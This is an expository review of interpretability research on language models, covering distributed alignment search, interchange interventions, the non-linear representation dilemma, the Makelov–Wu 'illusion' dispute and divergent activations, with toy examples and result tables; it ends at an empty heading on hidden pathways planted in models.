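A weighted combination of all three algorithms reached a Jensen–Shannon similarity of 0.915 to 0.995 across ten models. High scores are easier to get with only three possible pronouns than with a list of 20 facts. In nine of the ten models, every algorithm scored above 0.85 on its own. Leaving out the technician's pronoun never changed the combined score by more than 0.024, and in OLMo 2 13B the score went up. Trinley and colleagues conclude that the models rely mainly on recency and stereotypes. The overlap between the technician's pronoun and the stereotype makes it harder to tell how much each contributes.

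DAS did not identify the components involved, so the researchers looked for them separately. In OLMo 2 1B, they found 11 attention heads that seemed to copy the technician's pronoun. Ablating these heads cut accuracy from 94% to 16% on 50 test passages, while ablating 11 random heads lowered it by 7 points.

### Comparing quantities with units

Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m? The textbook method is to convert both to the same unit and compare. On a logarithmic scale, the difference between the quantities is the difference between the numbers plus the difference between the units:

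log(110) − log(1.2) + log(0.01) − log(1) ≈ 1.96 − 2 = −0.04.

The result is negative, so 1.2 m is slightly larger. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models became less accurate as this difference approached zero.

To find out why, they fitted regressions that predict how strongly a model prefers one answer to the other. The table gives results for Qwen3 4B on metric lengths. R² is the share of variation in the model's preference that the regression explains on new examples. Close comparisons are those where the difference is at most 0.2 in either direction.

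| What the regression knows | R², all comparisons | R², close comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Exact difference between the quantities | 0.690 | 0.022 |
| Both quantities on a common scale | 0.692 | 0.035 |
| Exact differences between numbers and between units | 0.712 | 0.063 |
| Only which number and which unit is larger | 0.817 | 0.763 |

When two quantities are close in size, knowing which number and which unit is larger predicts the model's answer far better than knowing the exact sizes. The model seems to treat the number and the unit as separate pieces of evidence. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the first quantity has the larger number and the second has the larger unit, and the model has no precise way to resolve the conflict.

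Because the regressions describe only the model's outputs, Sasaki and colleagues also intervened on the parts of the activations that they had aligned with each variable. Changing the number difference or the unit difference moved the answer in the expected direction more effectively than changing the variables from the rival explanations. This is evidence against the hypothesis that the models only convert both quantities to a common scale and compare them, but it does not rule out that they sometimes convert.

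### A grammatical variable across training and languages

Other studies test when a single variable appears, or how widely a model uses it. In "Who did the teacher like?", "who" is the object of "like" but comes at the front of the sentence. Linguists call "who" the filler and the empty place after "like" the gap. A model should predict a question mark after "Who did the teacher like", but an object such as "him" after "Did the teacher like".

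Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, looked for a variable that represents whether a filler is present. They studied a network with the same design as GPT-2 small, trained on 100 million words chosen to resemble what an English-speaking child encounters by about age 12. At each of 12 layers and 6 token positions, they trained DAS to find a single direction and measured how far a swap along that direction moved the log odds from the base continuation ("him") towards the source continuation (a question mark). A score near 0 means the swap had almost no effect.

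The best score rose from about 0.8 after one million tokens of training to about 3 after ten million and 10.6 after 100 million. Children show some sensitivity to fillers and gaps by about 18 months of age, so the network needed far more language than they do.

The researchers also tried fronted objects, as in "The book, the author read". Directions learned from fronted objects scored 7.8 on questions, while those learned from questions scored 6.2 on fronted objects. The researchers had expected the opposite, because questions are much more common. Both scores were lower than when the training and test sentences were of the same kind, so the network appears to use partly the same mechanism for both.

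In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) tested whether such directions work across languages. They studied fillers and gaps, verb agreement and pronoun gender, using up to fifteen languages and four models. A direction learned in one language usually affected the same construction in others, and the effect was stronger when the languages had similar grammar. The direction had much less effect on other constructions, or when the researchers replaced the expected continuations with unrelated words. These controls make it unlikely that the directions simply push the model towards particular words.

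Both studies show that a shared direction influences the grammar of a sentence, but they give little evidence about how the model detects that a filler is present. Neither study compared rival algorithms for the filler and gap, and their score does not measure how often a swap changes the model's top prediction.

### Can a confirmed variable predict mistakes?

If a model answers correctly because it computes a certain variable, then checking that variable on a new input might reveal whether to trust the answer. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested this on Llama 3 8B. Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, starts from a variable that DAS has already located on familiar inputs:

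1. Run the model on the new input, and record its answer and the variable's activations.
2. Copy these activations into runs on several familiar inputs that the model answers correctly.
3. Count how often the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The more often it does, the more likely the new answer is to be right.

In the indirect-object task, for example, one variable records whether the answer is the first or the second name. Suppose the model completes a new sentence with the first name. If it chose that name by computing this variable, then copying the variable's value into the sentence about Mary and John should produce "Mary". If it doesn't, the model probably reached its answer to the new sentence in some other way, and that answer is more likely to be wrong.

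For each of five tasks, the researchers chose two ways of changing the inputs that lowered the model's accuracy. They compared their method with the model's own confidence and with a probe trained to predict correctness from the last token of the prompt. The table shows one change per task. Each score is the chance that the method ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. For confidence, the table uses the best of four ways of calculating it.

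| Task and change | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price ranges, different currency format | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Indirect objects, names from another language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Facts from RAVEL, new examples in the prompt | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Multiple-choice exam questions, distracting text | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Following an instruction, longer prompt | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |

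Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes to the inputs, and its average score was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods. Its advantage was smaller on familiar inputs, where the probe beat it on three of the five tasks. The probe's accuracy often dropped when the inputs changed, perhaps because it had relied on patterns that happened to go with correct answers in the familiar inputs.

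This is some of the best evidence that a variable found by intervention can be useful outside the experiment that located it. But some variables in early layers had high IIA and still predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. To predict mistakes, researchers need a variable that the model sometimes fails to compute.

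### The tasks covered so far

Most of these experiments use short inputs built from templates, and most of the answers are a single word or a choice between two options. The hypothesised algorithms usually have one to three variables. The most elaborate one, for belief tracking, handles only two characters, two containers and two drinks. The passages about pronouns contain at most one distracting sentence. The lists with 10,000 tokens of filler are much longer, but the filler contains nothing the model has to remember.

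Researchers also tend to choose tasks the model already does well. Wu and colleagues kept the width of the price range between $2.50 and $7.50 because Alpaca made too many errors outside those limits. The BERT and belief-tracking experiments used only examples the model had answered correctly.

The multiple-choice exam questions are closer to ordinary use, since they cover subjects from international law to abstract algebra. But the algorithm that Huang and colleagues tested on them describes only how a model picks an option, not how it works out the answer to a legal or algebraic question.

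## Can the search for a variable produce a match by itself?

Interchange interventions often fail until the researcher finds the right coordinates for the activations. But a change of coordinates can also make a network pass a test it should fail. One of the adders described earlier had three hidden units, h₁, h₂ and h₃, which held a+b, a+b+c and c. Its output copied only h₂, so copying h₁ from the run on (2, 4, 7) into the run on (1, 2, 3) left the output at 6.

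Suppose we describe the same units by three new numbers: z₁ = h₁, z₂ = h₂ − h₁ and z₃ = h₃. We swap z₁, then convert back.

| | z₁ | z₂ | z₃ | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (1, 2, 3) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Source (2, 4, 7) | 6 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 13 | 7 | 13 |
| Base after swapping z₁ | 6 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 3 | 9 |

The output is now 9, matching the algorithm that starts by computing a+b, and the swap works equally well for every other pair of inputs. The network itself has no link from a+b to the output, but the new coordinates add one because converting back computes h₂ as z₁ + z₂. No rotation of the three units can add this link, but a less restricted map can.

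Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the alignment map may be any invertible function at all. They proved that every algorithm for a task then counts as an abstraction of every network that solves the task, provided that five assumptions hold:

1. **Countable inputs.** One could number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of text and of digital images.
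2. **No lost information.** Two different inputs never produce the same activations in a layer.
3. **Reachable outputs.** For each layer and each possible answer, some setting of the layer's activations makes the network give that answer.
4. **Enough room.** The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
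5. **Correct answers.** The network solves the task.

These conditions are mild. Sutter and colleagues also proved that a transformer with random weights satisfies the second with probability 1, if we ignore rounding. When they ran 1.28 million random inputs through a small trained network, no two produced the same activations. The third can fail in a language model with a large vocabulary, though in practice such models seem able to produce every token.

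### Why the proof works

The proof builds a map that contains the answers. Suppose we have any network that correctly adds three whole numbers, a, b and c, and we want to show that it computes a+b first.

Actual inputs produce only countably many activation vectors, which leaves almost all of the continuous space of possible vectors unused. The map can therefore give every input its own code and arrange the new coordinates so that each one alone identifies the input. For example, on the input (1, 2, 3), the coordinate that stands for a+b holds a code for the whole input, which is enough to compute that a+b is 3.

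Suppose we now copy this coordinate from the run on (2, 4, 7). The resulting vector has the source's code in one coordinate and the base's code in the others. No real input produces this mixture, so we can choose which activations it converts back to. The algorithm predicts an output of 6 + 3 = 9. By the third assumption, some activation vector makes the network output 9, and by continuity, infinitely many nearby vectors do too. We pick an unused one and assign it to the mixture.

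Doing the same for every other pair gives an IIA of 100%. To show that the network computes b+c first, we would assign the same mixture to a vector that makes the network output 12. The network would stay the same, and only the lookup table inside the map would change.

### Three kinds of map on a small network

A proof that such a map exists does not tell us whether gradient descent would ever find one. Sutter and colleagues tried this on the hierarchical equality task, using a three-layer network like the one in the original DAS experiments. They compared three kinds of map:

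- **Identity:** swap individual neurons, chosen one at a time.
- **Linear:** rotate the activations first, as DAS does.
- **Non-linear:** pass the activations through a reversible neural network, which can run backwards to convert them back after the swap.

The identity map generally did worst. With linear maps, the two algorithms that compare pairs of objects scored well in layer 1 and much lower in layer 3, as in the original experiments. With non-linear maps, both algorithms scored close to 100% in every layer. Whether the network appears to have merged the two relations by layer 3 therefore depends on which maps the researcher allows.

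The non-linear map also produced a match in networks with random weights, which cannot do the task. In the first layer, the best of five runs reached an IIA of over 80%, where guessing would give about 50%. As the network trained, simpler maps gradually reached similar accuracy.

The one exception was the "first object" algorithm, which stores the first object and does everything else in one step. Its IIA stayed near 50% with all three kinds of map, although the theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists. To find out why, Sutter and colleagues measured IIA on the same pairs they had used to train the map. With 1.28 million training pairs it never exceeded 55%, but with only 1,000 it passed 99%. The map could memorise the smaller set but probably lacked the capacity to memorise the larger one.

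The trained network also makes this variable hard to extract. In the raw inputs, the closest pairs that agree on both relations are about twice as close together as the closest pairs that don't. By layer 3, they are about 45 times as close. The identity of the first object is still encoded, but only in tiny differences between activations.

### An untrained language model passes the test

The second experiment used Pythia, a family of language models whose developers published copies saved throughout training. The correct continuation of "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" is "Juana". The hypothesised algorithm uses one variable to record whether the first or the second name is repeated, then outputs the other name.

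Of the four sizes tested, only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task. Yet untrained models of all four sizes reached an IIA of almost 100% with a non-linear map at the middle layer. The two smallest models scored lower after full training than before, perhaps because training had made their activations point in similar directions, which makes inputs harder to tell apart.

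Untrained models violate the fifth assumption, but this matters less than it might seem. A swap between two different inputs creates a mixture that the network never reaches on its own. The map can convert this mixture into activations that produce the predicted name, even if the network could not produce that name without help.

In the 410-million-parameter model, accuracy on the task began to rise after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map gave a near-perfect IIA at every stage, even before training. The linear map's IIA rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy, as a test of what the model has learned should. But it sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, so a linear map may also do part of the task.

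The researchers repeated the experiment on five other training runs of this model and found perfect non-linear matches in most of them. One of the models never learned the task, and in another the search failed, possibly because they had not tuned it.

### Two rival algorithms with a known winner

The experiments so far leave open which algorithm the trained networks follow. Sutter and colleagues therefore used interchange intervention training to build networks that follow a chosen one. The task has three pairs of objects, and the answer is "true" if the middle pair matches and at least one of the others does too. A network could reach it in two ways:

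- Check whether the first two pairs both match and whether the last two both match, then say "true" if either check succeeds.
- Check whether the middle pair matches and whether at least one outer pair does, then say "true" if both checks succeed.

The researchers trained two networks, one to follow each algorithm in its second layer. With linear maps at that layer, the algorithm a network was trained to follow scored 100%, while the other algorithm scored about 75% in one network and 65% in the other. With non-linear maps, the other algorithm also scored almost 100%.

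This result is the most damaging one for flexible maps. In their 2023 paper on DAS, Geiger and colleagues recommended comparing IIA between algorithms when none reaches 100%, since the higher score indicates the better approximation. That comparison works only if the map is limited enough that the wrong algorithm scores lower.

### The dilemma

A researcher who allows only linear maps assumes that the network stores its variables along directions in activation space. If the network stores a variable in some other way, the search will miss it, and the researcher may reject a correct algorithm. But if the researcher allows any map, the search will confirm any algorithm being tested. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, and they know of no principled way to choose a class of maps between these extremes.

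How serious the problem is depends on how often networks store variables non-linearly. Some small recurrent networks do this when they learn to repeat a sequence of symbols. They can represent each symbol by a vector's direction and its position in the sequence by the vector's length, so the vectors for a symbol at different positions lie along the same line. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) knew of no case in which a pretrained large language model stores a causal variable non-linearly. Language models seem to place the days of the week on a circle, but a circle lies in a plane, which a linear map can isolate.

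That is some support for linear maps in language models, though most searches have been limited to linear variables. The dilemma also makes it hard to interpret the higher scores that the non-linear extensions of DAS achieved on the attributes of cities.

Researchers who train probes had the same argument years earlier, because a powerful enough probe can learn a task that the network never performs. Some proposed limiting the probe's capacity, and others proposed reporting its accuracy together with its complexity, or measuring how much information it takes to describe the probe and its errors. These proposals did not settle the argument, but each has a counterpart for alignment maps.

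It is probably most informative to report IIA for maps of increasing size. In the larger Pythia model, maps with one or two layers did as well as the eight-layer map only after enough training. The eight-layer map's score alone would not have shown this change. Sutter and colleagues could not formally justify the conclusion they found tempting, that the model represents the variable linearly. Linear maps can also be large, since a rotation matrix for a site with 512 activations has about 260,000 entries.

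### Testing the map on new inputs

The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists. Constructing the map in the proof requires knowing the network and every input in advance, which Sutter and colleagues describe as a form of extreme overfitting. The map is not useful for inputs left out of its construction, so testing on new inputs should expose the overfitting, provided they differ from the original inputs in the right way.

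In the main Pythia experiment, the test sentences did not appear in the data used to train the maps, but many of the names did. With separate sets of names for training and testing the maps, even complex maps failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, the non-linear map still scored perfectly and the linear map did reasonably well. Changing the names therefore distinguished a match that depended on the model's training from one that the search had produced.

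New inputs do not always help this much. In the hierarchical equality task, the objects are random vectors, so practically every object in the test set was new. The non-linear map still scored over 80% on a network with random weights, apparently because the map had learned something general about comparing objects that the network had not. A researcher can discover this only by also running the search on an untrained network.

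### Untrained networks and arbitrary labels as controls

Wu and colleagues ran this control for their study of price ranges in Alpaca. Alpaca is based on LLaMA, so they applied Boundless DAS to the first layer of a LLaMA model with random weights. IIA ranged from 0% to 69%, depending on the token. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 66%, so even the highest score was only slightly better. But the untrained model got almost none of the questions right by itself, so even this score came from the search. When the researchers applied the same rotation to another LLaMA model with different random weights, IIA fell to 0%.

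An untrained network is an imperfect control because training can make a match harder to find, as it did in the smallest Pythia models. The untrained network can then score higher than the trained one. Another control keeps the trained network but changes the answers that the search must produce. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) used this control to compare methods for finding a single direction that carries a grammatical feature.

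In one task, a model should continue a sentence with "he" or "she" to match a person mentioned earlier. The control replaces "he" with "dog" and "she" with "give" and repeats the search. The model still represents the person's gender, but it should not already connect gender with these two words. If a swap along the learned direction reliably changes "dog" to "give", the search has created the connection.

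The table gives results for three Pythia models, averaged over all tasks. Effect is how far a swap moves the log odds from the base's answer towards the source's. Selectivity is how much larger the effect is for the real answers than for the arbitrary ones. The difference-in-means method uses the direction from one class's average activation to the other's.

| Model | DAS: effect | DAS: selectivity | Probe: effect | Probe: selectivity | Difference in means: effect | Difference in means: selectivity |
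|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 7.60 | 2.87 | 2.70 | 2.86 | 2.12 | 2.15 |
| 410M | 10.24 | 3.96 | 3.69 | 4.20 | 3.22 | 3.33 |
| 6.9B | 9.95 | 2.48 | 3.42 | 3.79 | 2.91 | 2.85 |

DAS had by far the largest effects, but subtracting the effect on arbitrary words removed much of this advantage. In the largest model, DAS was less selective than either alternative. Only DAS is trained on the model's output, so only DAS can learn to push the model towards "dog" or "give".

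Arora and colleagues also applied DAS to copies of a Pythia model from different stages of training, and it had some effect at every stage, even before training began. These searches could choose only one direction, so restricting the map to linear functions does not remove the problem. The locations DAS identified were more trustworthy than the size of its effects, because DAS and probes largely agreed on which words and layers mattered most.

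### The dead salmon

In 2009, the neuroscientist Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and gave it the task of judging their emotions. Under the standard analysis of the time, activity in parts of its brain appeared to predict the emotional situations. The researchers had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 10,000 tests will produce about 500 false alarms.

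Méloux and colleagues produced a comparable result with BERT. They gave the model random weights, ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews, and averaged its activations over each sentence. Several of the main directions of variation correlated significantly with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance on sentences it wasn't trained on.

Other researchers have reported similar failures. Heatmaps that are supposed to show which pixels an image classifier relies on can look just as plausible after someone randomises the classifier's weights. Sparse autoencoders also find features that seem meaningful in transformers with random weights.

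The comparison with the salmon is not exact. The fish received no information about the photographs, while a random BERT receives the text and, by the argument in the theorem's second assumption, probably loses none of it. Words such as "awful" affect the activations in ways a probe can learn to use. The probe's accuracy is therefore real, but it doesn't show that BERT has learned to judge sentiment.

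Méloux and colleagues propose a statistical test in which researchers analyse the trained network and many randomised copies with the same method, and accept a finding only if it is clearly stronger in the trained network. When applied to probes, the test removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects look much smaller. They call it a very low bar, because a trained network can beat random ones and still follow a different algorithm from the one proposed. They also think the problem is more fundamental than in the salmon study, where correcting for the number of tests was enough. Data from a neural network may fit several explanations even after that correction.

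### Does a rock run every program?

Philosophers encountered an earlier version of this problem. One early theory held that a physical system carries out a computation if its states map onto the computation's states in the right order. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that this makes computation trivial. For example, suppose a machine alternates between two states, A and B, and a rock warming in the sun passes through 10, 11, 12 and 13 degrees. If we label 10 and 12 degrees "A" and 11 and 13 degrees "B", the rock carries out the machine's computation under this theory. With other labels, it would carry out a different one.

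David Chalmers answered in 1996 that a mapping has to do more than match one sequence of events. Each part of the computation's states needs its own counterpart in the physical system, and the causal relations between the parts must match too. The rock fails because nothing about it determines what would have happened if the machine had been in another state.

Causal abstraction formalizes a similar requirement, that the network and the algorithm respond alike to interventions. Geiger and colleagues point out that the new theorem is therefore a stronger triviality argument than Putnam's or Searle's. It applies even when the mapping is correct for every relevant counterfactual.

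Philosophers might respond by allowing only "natural" mappings, or by requiring an independent reason to think that an internal state represents what the mapping assigns to it. Geiger and colleagues note that either restriction needs a justification from outside the theory that explaining something means knowing how to change it. Under that theory, even a contrived mapping counts as an explanation, because it lets a researcher fully control the network in terms of the algorithm's variables.

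They accept this consequence. In their view, a network implements an algorithm if some invertible map makes the two match, but some true claims of this kind explain nothing. Their example is a circuit for hierarchical equality. One unit computes whether the first pair matches, but nothing depends on it. A second unit computes the whole answer directly from the four objects. After a change of variables like the one for the adder at the start, this circuit implements the algorithm that checks whether each pair matches and then combines the results, though most people would hesitate to say that it solves the task that way.

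Geiger and colleagues trace this hesitation to what people want from an explanation. Researchers see only a small sample of a system's behaviour and want to know what it will do on other inputs or after more training. Suppose a child can solve the task with shapes and faces. If we explain this by saying the child compares each pair and then compares the results, we should expect the child to succeed with arrows too, as long as the child can tell up from down. A map built only to fit the shapes and faces gives us no reason to expect success with arrows.

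Geiger and colleagues favour maps that follow the network's own way of encoding information, because only those are likely to keep working on new inputs. They say linear maps may suit some networks and tasks, while others may need more complex geometry. As evidence that linear maps can follow a network's own encoding, they cite the study in which variables found by DAS helped predict whether Llama would answer correctly after the prompts changed.

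They also report that Sutter and colleagues had great difficulty finding the contrived maps. That was true for the "first object" algorithm, but gradient descent found maps for untrained Pythia models. Those maps fail the proposed standard when the names change. The match on small random networks holds for new objects, but one can reject it because the algorithm doesn't predict even the network's ordinary answers.

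The networks trained to follow a known algorithm are a harder case because they answer correctly, and the flexible map gives the rival algorithm a near-perfect score on new examples too. A researcher could reject the rival by its predictions only by finding a kind of input on which the rival's map fails and the planted algorithm's does not. Sutter and colleagues did not look for one, and in their experiments only the restriction to simpler maps distinguished the two algorithms.

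## Can an intervention create the effect it is meant to reveal?

A flexible alignment map can make almost any algorithm fit a network. Restricting the search to rotations does not fully solve the problem, because swapping activations along even one direction can put the network in a state that no real input produces. The output may then change as predicted, but through a part of the network that normally does nothing.

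### A swap that works through an unused value

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that copies its input x to its output. Its hidden state and output are

(h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), output = 2h₂ + h₃.

The output ignores h₁. It would respond to h₂, but h₂ is 0 on every real input. Only h₃ carries x to the output.

Let the base input be 1 and the source input 5. We swap along the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which does not involve h₃. The base state's component along v is 1/√2 and the source state's is 5/√2, so we add (4/√2)v = (2, 2, 0) to the base state.

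| | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Source | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Base after swapping h₁ | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Base after swapping h₂ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Base after swapping h₃ | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Base after swapping along v | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

For every pair of inputs, swapping along v works as well as swapping h₃. With base x and source x′, h₂ becomes (x′ − x)/2, so the output is (x′ − x) + x = x′. A researcher who tested only v would measure an IIA of 100% and might conclude that the network sends x through h₁ and h₂.

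The direction v combines h₁, which differs between the inputs but cannot affect the output, with h₂, which could affect the output but doesn't vary. Makelov and colleagues call h₁ causally disconnected and h₂ dormant. Swapping along v turns the difference in h₁ into a change in h₂. They also prove that an equal mixture of a disconnected and a dormant direction has the largest effect.

### The same effect in GPT-2

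Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in GPT-2 small, on the task with Mary and John. In the circuit Wang and colleagues found, heads in layers 7 and 8 pass the repeated name's position to the name-copying heads, which start at layer 9. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but seemed to contribute little.

This MLP's 3,072 hidden activations affect the rest of the network only through a matrix that turns them into 768 numbers. At least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activations therefore have no effect on the output. These dimensions form the matrix's null space, and the remaining dimensions, which can affect the output, form its row space.

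The researchers used DAS to find two directions for the name's position, one in the MLP and one in the residual stream after layer 8. They then split each direction into two parts and swapped along each part separately. Because the residual stream has no single output matrix, they split its direction into the part that three of the name-copying heads can read and the part those heads cannot read. The middle column of the table shows the percentage of the model's preference for the correct name, measured in log odds, that each swap removed. A value above 100% means the model usually prefers the wrong name.

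| What the researchers swapped | Preference removed | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All the MLP's hidden activations | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| its row-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| its null-space part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| the part the heads can read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| the part the heads ignore | 13.9% | 0.4% |

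The MLP direction behaves much like v. It removes almost half of the preference, but most of this effect disappears without the null-space part, which has no effect by itself. Swapping the whole MLP makes the model slightly more confident in the correct name. The residual-stream direction keeps most of its effect without the part that doesn't affect the heads.

The MLP result held on test sentences with new names, objects, places and templates, so overfitting does not explain it. The swap works on these sentences because the disconnected part carries information about the name's position.

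The effect did not depend on what the MLP had learned either. When the researchers put an MLP with random weights in the same place and ran DAS on it, they found a direction with an even larger effect. They argue that most MLPs between two components that communicate through the residual stream will contain such a direction. The MLP reads the stream, so its hidden activations usually encode the variable, and its output matrix can write almost any vector back.

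They found a similar pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL, a larger model. For example, DAS found MLP directions that made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect disappeared when they removed the null-space part of those directions. This may also explain why researchers can change a fact by editing a layer that doesn't seem to store it. The edit can create a new path to the output, so its success is poor evidence of where the fact was stored.

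### The reply, and what the two sides disagree about

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. In their view, these directions reflect how networks distribute information, and a good method should find them.

They first argue that the null-space test also rejects h₃, the direction that everyone accepts as genuine. The row-space part of (0, 0, 1) is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along this shorter vector changes the output from 1 to only 1.8, which is 20% of the original effect. But this figure depends on the vector's length, and when Makelov and colleagues rescale each part to length 1, the swap gives the full 5. The reply's prediction that rescaling would shrink the effect further is incorrect.

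The reply is still right that the test can't single out h₃. After rescaling, v passes too, because its row-space part points in the same direction as h₃'s. The toy network has only one direction that affects the output, and swapping along it always produces the source's answer. The test is more informative for an MLP, where hundreds of directions can affect the output.

Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. They regard an IIA of about 4% as a failure to find anything, and point out that the other score can be large when nothing important changes. If the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the swap has removed about half of the preference, but the model still gives the same answer. GPT-2's preference is much stronger, and removing 46.7% of it lowers the odds from roughly 33:1 to about 6:1. Makelov and colleagues consider this change important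 because several components contribute to the signal, and three changes of this size would flip the answer.

The reply's criticism of the experiment on facts is stronger. The researchers trained and tested each direction on a single pair of facts, so the search only had to find a direction that made the model return the source's answer for that pair.

The two sides largely agree on the facts. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with names, they measured an IIA of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, close to the original results. They also don't dispute that a swap can activate a pathway that is inactive on ordinary inputs. The two sides disagree about whether a direction counts as a representation if it controls the output only when someone changes it separately from the rest of the state.

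We can describe the toy network in coordinates that support the reply. Let p = h₁ + h₂ and q = h₂ − h₁. The output is then p + q + h₃, which on real inputs equals x − x + x, so q cancels p and h₃ supplies the output. Swapping along v replaces only p, which gives x′ − x + x = x′. In these coordinates, p is a genuine copy of x, and Wu and colleagues see no reason to prefer the original coordinates.

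Makelov and colleagues accept that the descriptions are mathematically equivalent and that the distinction is artificial in the toy network. But they think attention heads and MLPs in real models are meaningful units with different functions. They doubt that every MLP along the way contains strong signals that cancel almost exactly, especially since random weights produce the same effect.

Geiger, an author of the reply, also co-wrote the conference version of the original study, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024). This version keeps the word "illusion" but adds that the effect seems strongest when the search overfits a small dataset. It also recommends searching in the residual stream, where a signal cannot bypass the swap at the same token position.

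Much of the dispute therefore depends on what a researcher wants to conclude. Swapping along v shows a way to control the toy network, but not that x normally reaches the output through h₂.

### Activations outside the normal range

Every real input to the toy network produces a state of the form (x, 0, x), so the state (3, 2, 1) never occurs naturally. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) call such states divergent and examine how often interventions produce them.

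Even swapping the value of a single neuron can produce activations that don't occur naturally. Suppose the natural activations of two neurons fill a circle of radius 1. Combining the first value of (1, 0) with the second value of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. Grant and colleagues prove that if the natural activations form a convex shape, some swap will produce a point outside it unless the shape is a box aligned with the neuron axes.

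They then measured divergence in language models for three methods:

- mean-difference patching, which adds the difference between two classes' average activations
- replacing activations with their reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder
- Boundless DAS, in the experiment on price ranges in Alpaca

In each case, the changed activations differed more from natural activations than two natural samples differed from each other. Divergence therefore seems common, but these measurements do not show how often it leads to a wrong conclusion.

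Divergence is harmless for many purposes if it doesn't affect what later layers compute. A change v in the null space of a matrix W has no effect, since W(h + v) = Wh. If later layers use only the sign of a value, replacing 5 with 2 makes no difference, even if 2 never occurs alongside the other activations. But a divergence that is harmless for a claim about a whole layer may still affect a claim about individual weights inside it.

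It is more serious when the intervention opens a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on ordinary inputs. Grant and colleagues construct a network with three units, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0:

- u₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- u₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)
- u₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network answers "A" if the sum of its units is positive. The natural activations for class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and the natural activations for class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the class B activations should change the answer to "A".

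| Activations | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first input | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second input | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, either input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first input after the change | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second input after the change | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both answers change to "A", but the first changes only through u₃, which is 0 on all four natural inputs. Both would count as successes in the accuracy score.

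A hidden pathway can also change the network's behavior in ways the test misses. Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, and a context signal that can produce it. After the intervention on the first class-B input, the network still outputs "A" when the signal is weak, but outputs "C" once the signal exceeds 0.75. Without the intervention, even a signal of 1 would not produce "C". A researcher who tested only contexts with a weak signal would miss this change.

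### Keeping interventions closer to natural activations

Grant and colleagues propose training DAS to produce more natural activations. Suppose a swap should produce a state in which one variable is 3 and another is 5. They collect real inputs for which the algorithm gives these values and average the network's activations to obtain a target, t. If h′ is the vector after the swap, the added loss is

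L_natural = ½‖h′ − t‖² − ½ cos(h′, t),

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the vectors. The complete loss is L_DAS + εL_natural, and ε determines how much the extra term counts.

On the price task, small values of ε reduced divergence without lowering IIA. In a small artificial network, the researchers instead of the usual DAS loss used a version that applies only to the directions carrying the variables. This reduced divergence along those directions from 0.032 to 0.007, while IIA stayed above 99%. The resulting directions also worked better on classes that were not used in the search.

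The remedy reduces both harmless and harmful divergence, and even a small divergence can activate a hidden pathway. The researchers tested the second version only on artificial data, and they did not settle how to tell when a divergence is harmful.

### Hidden pathways planted in language models

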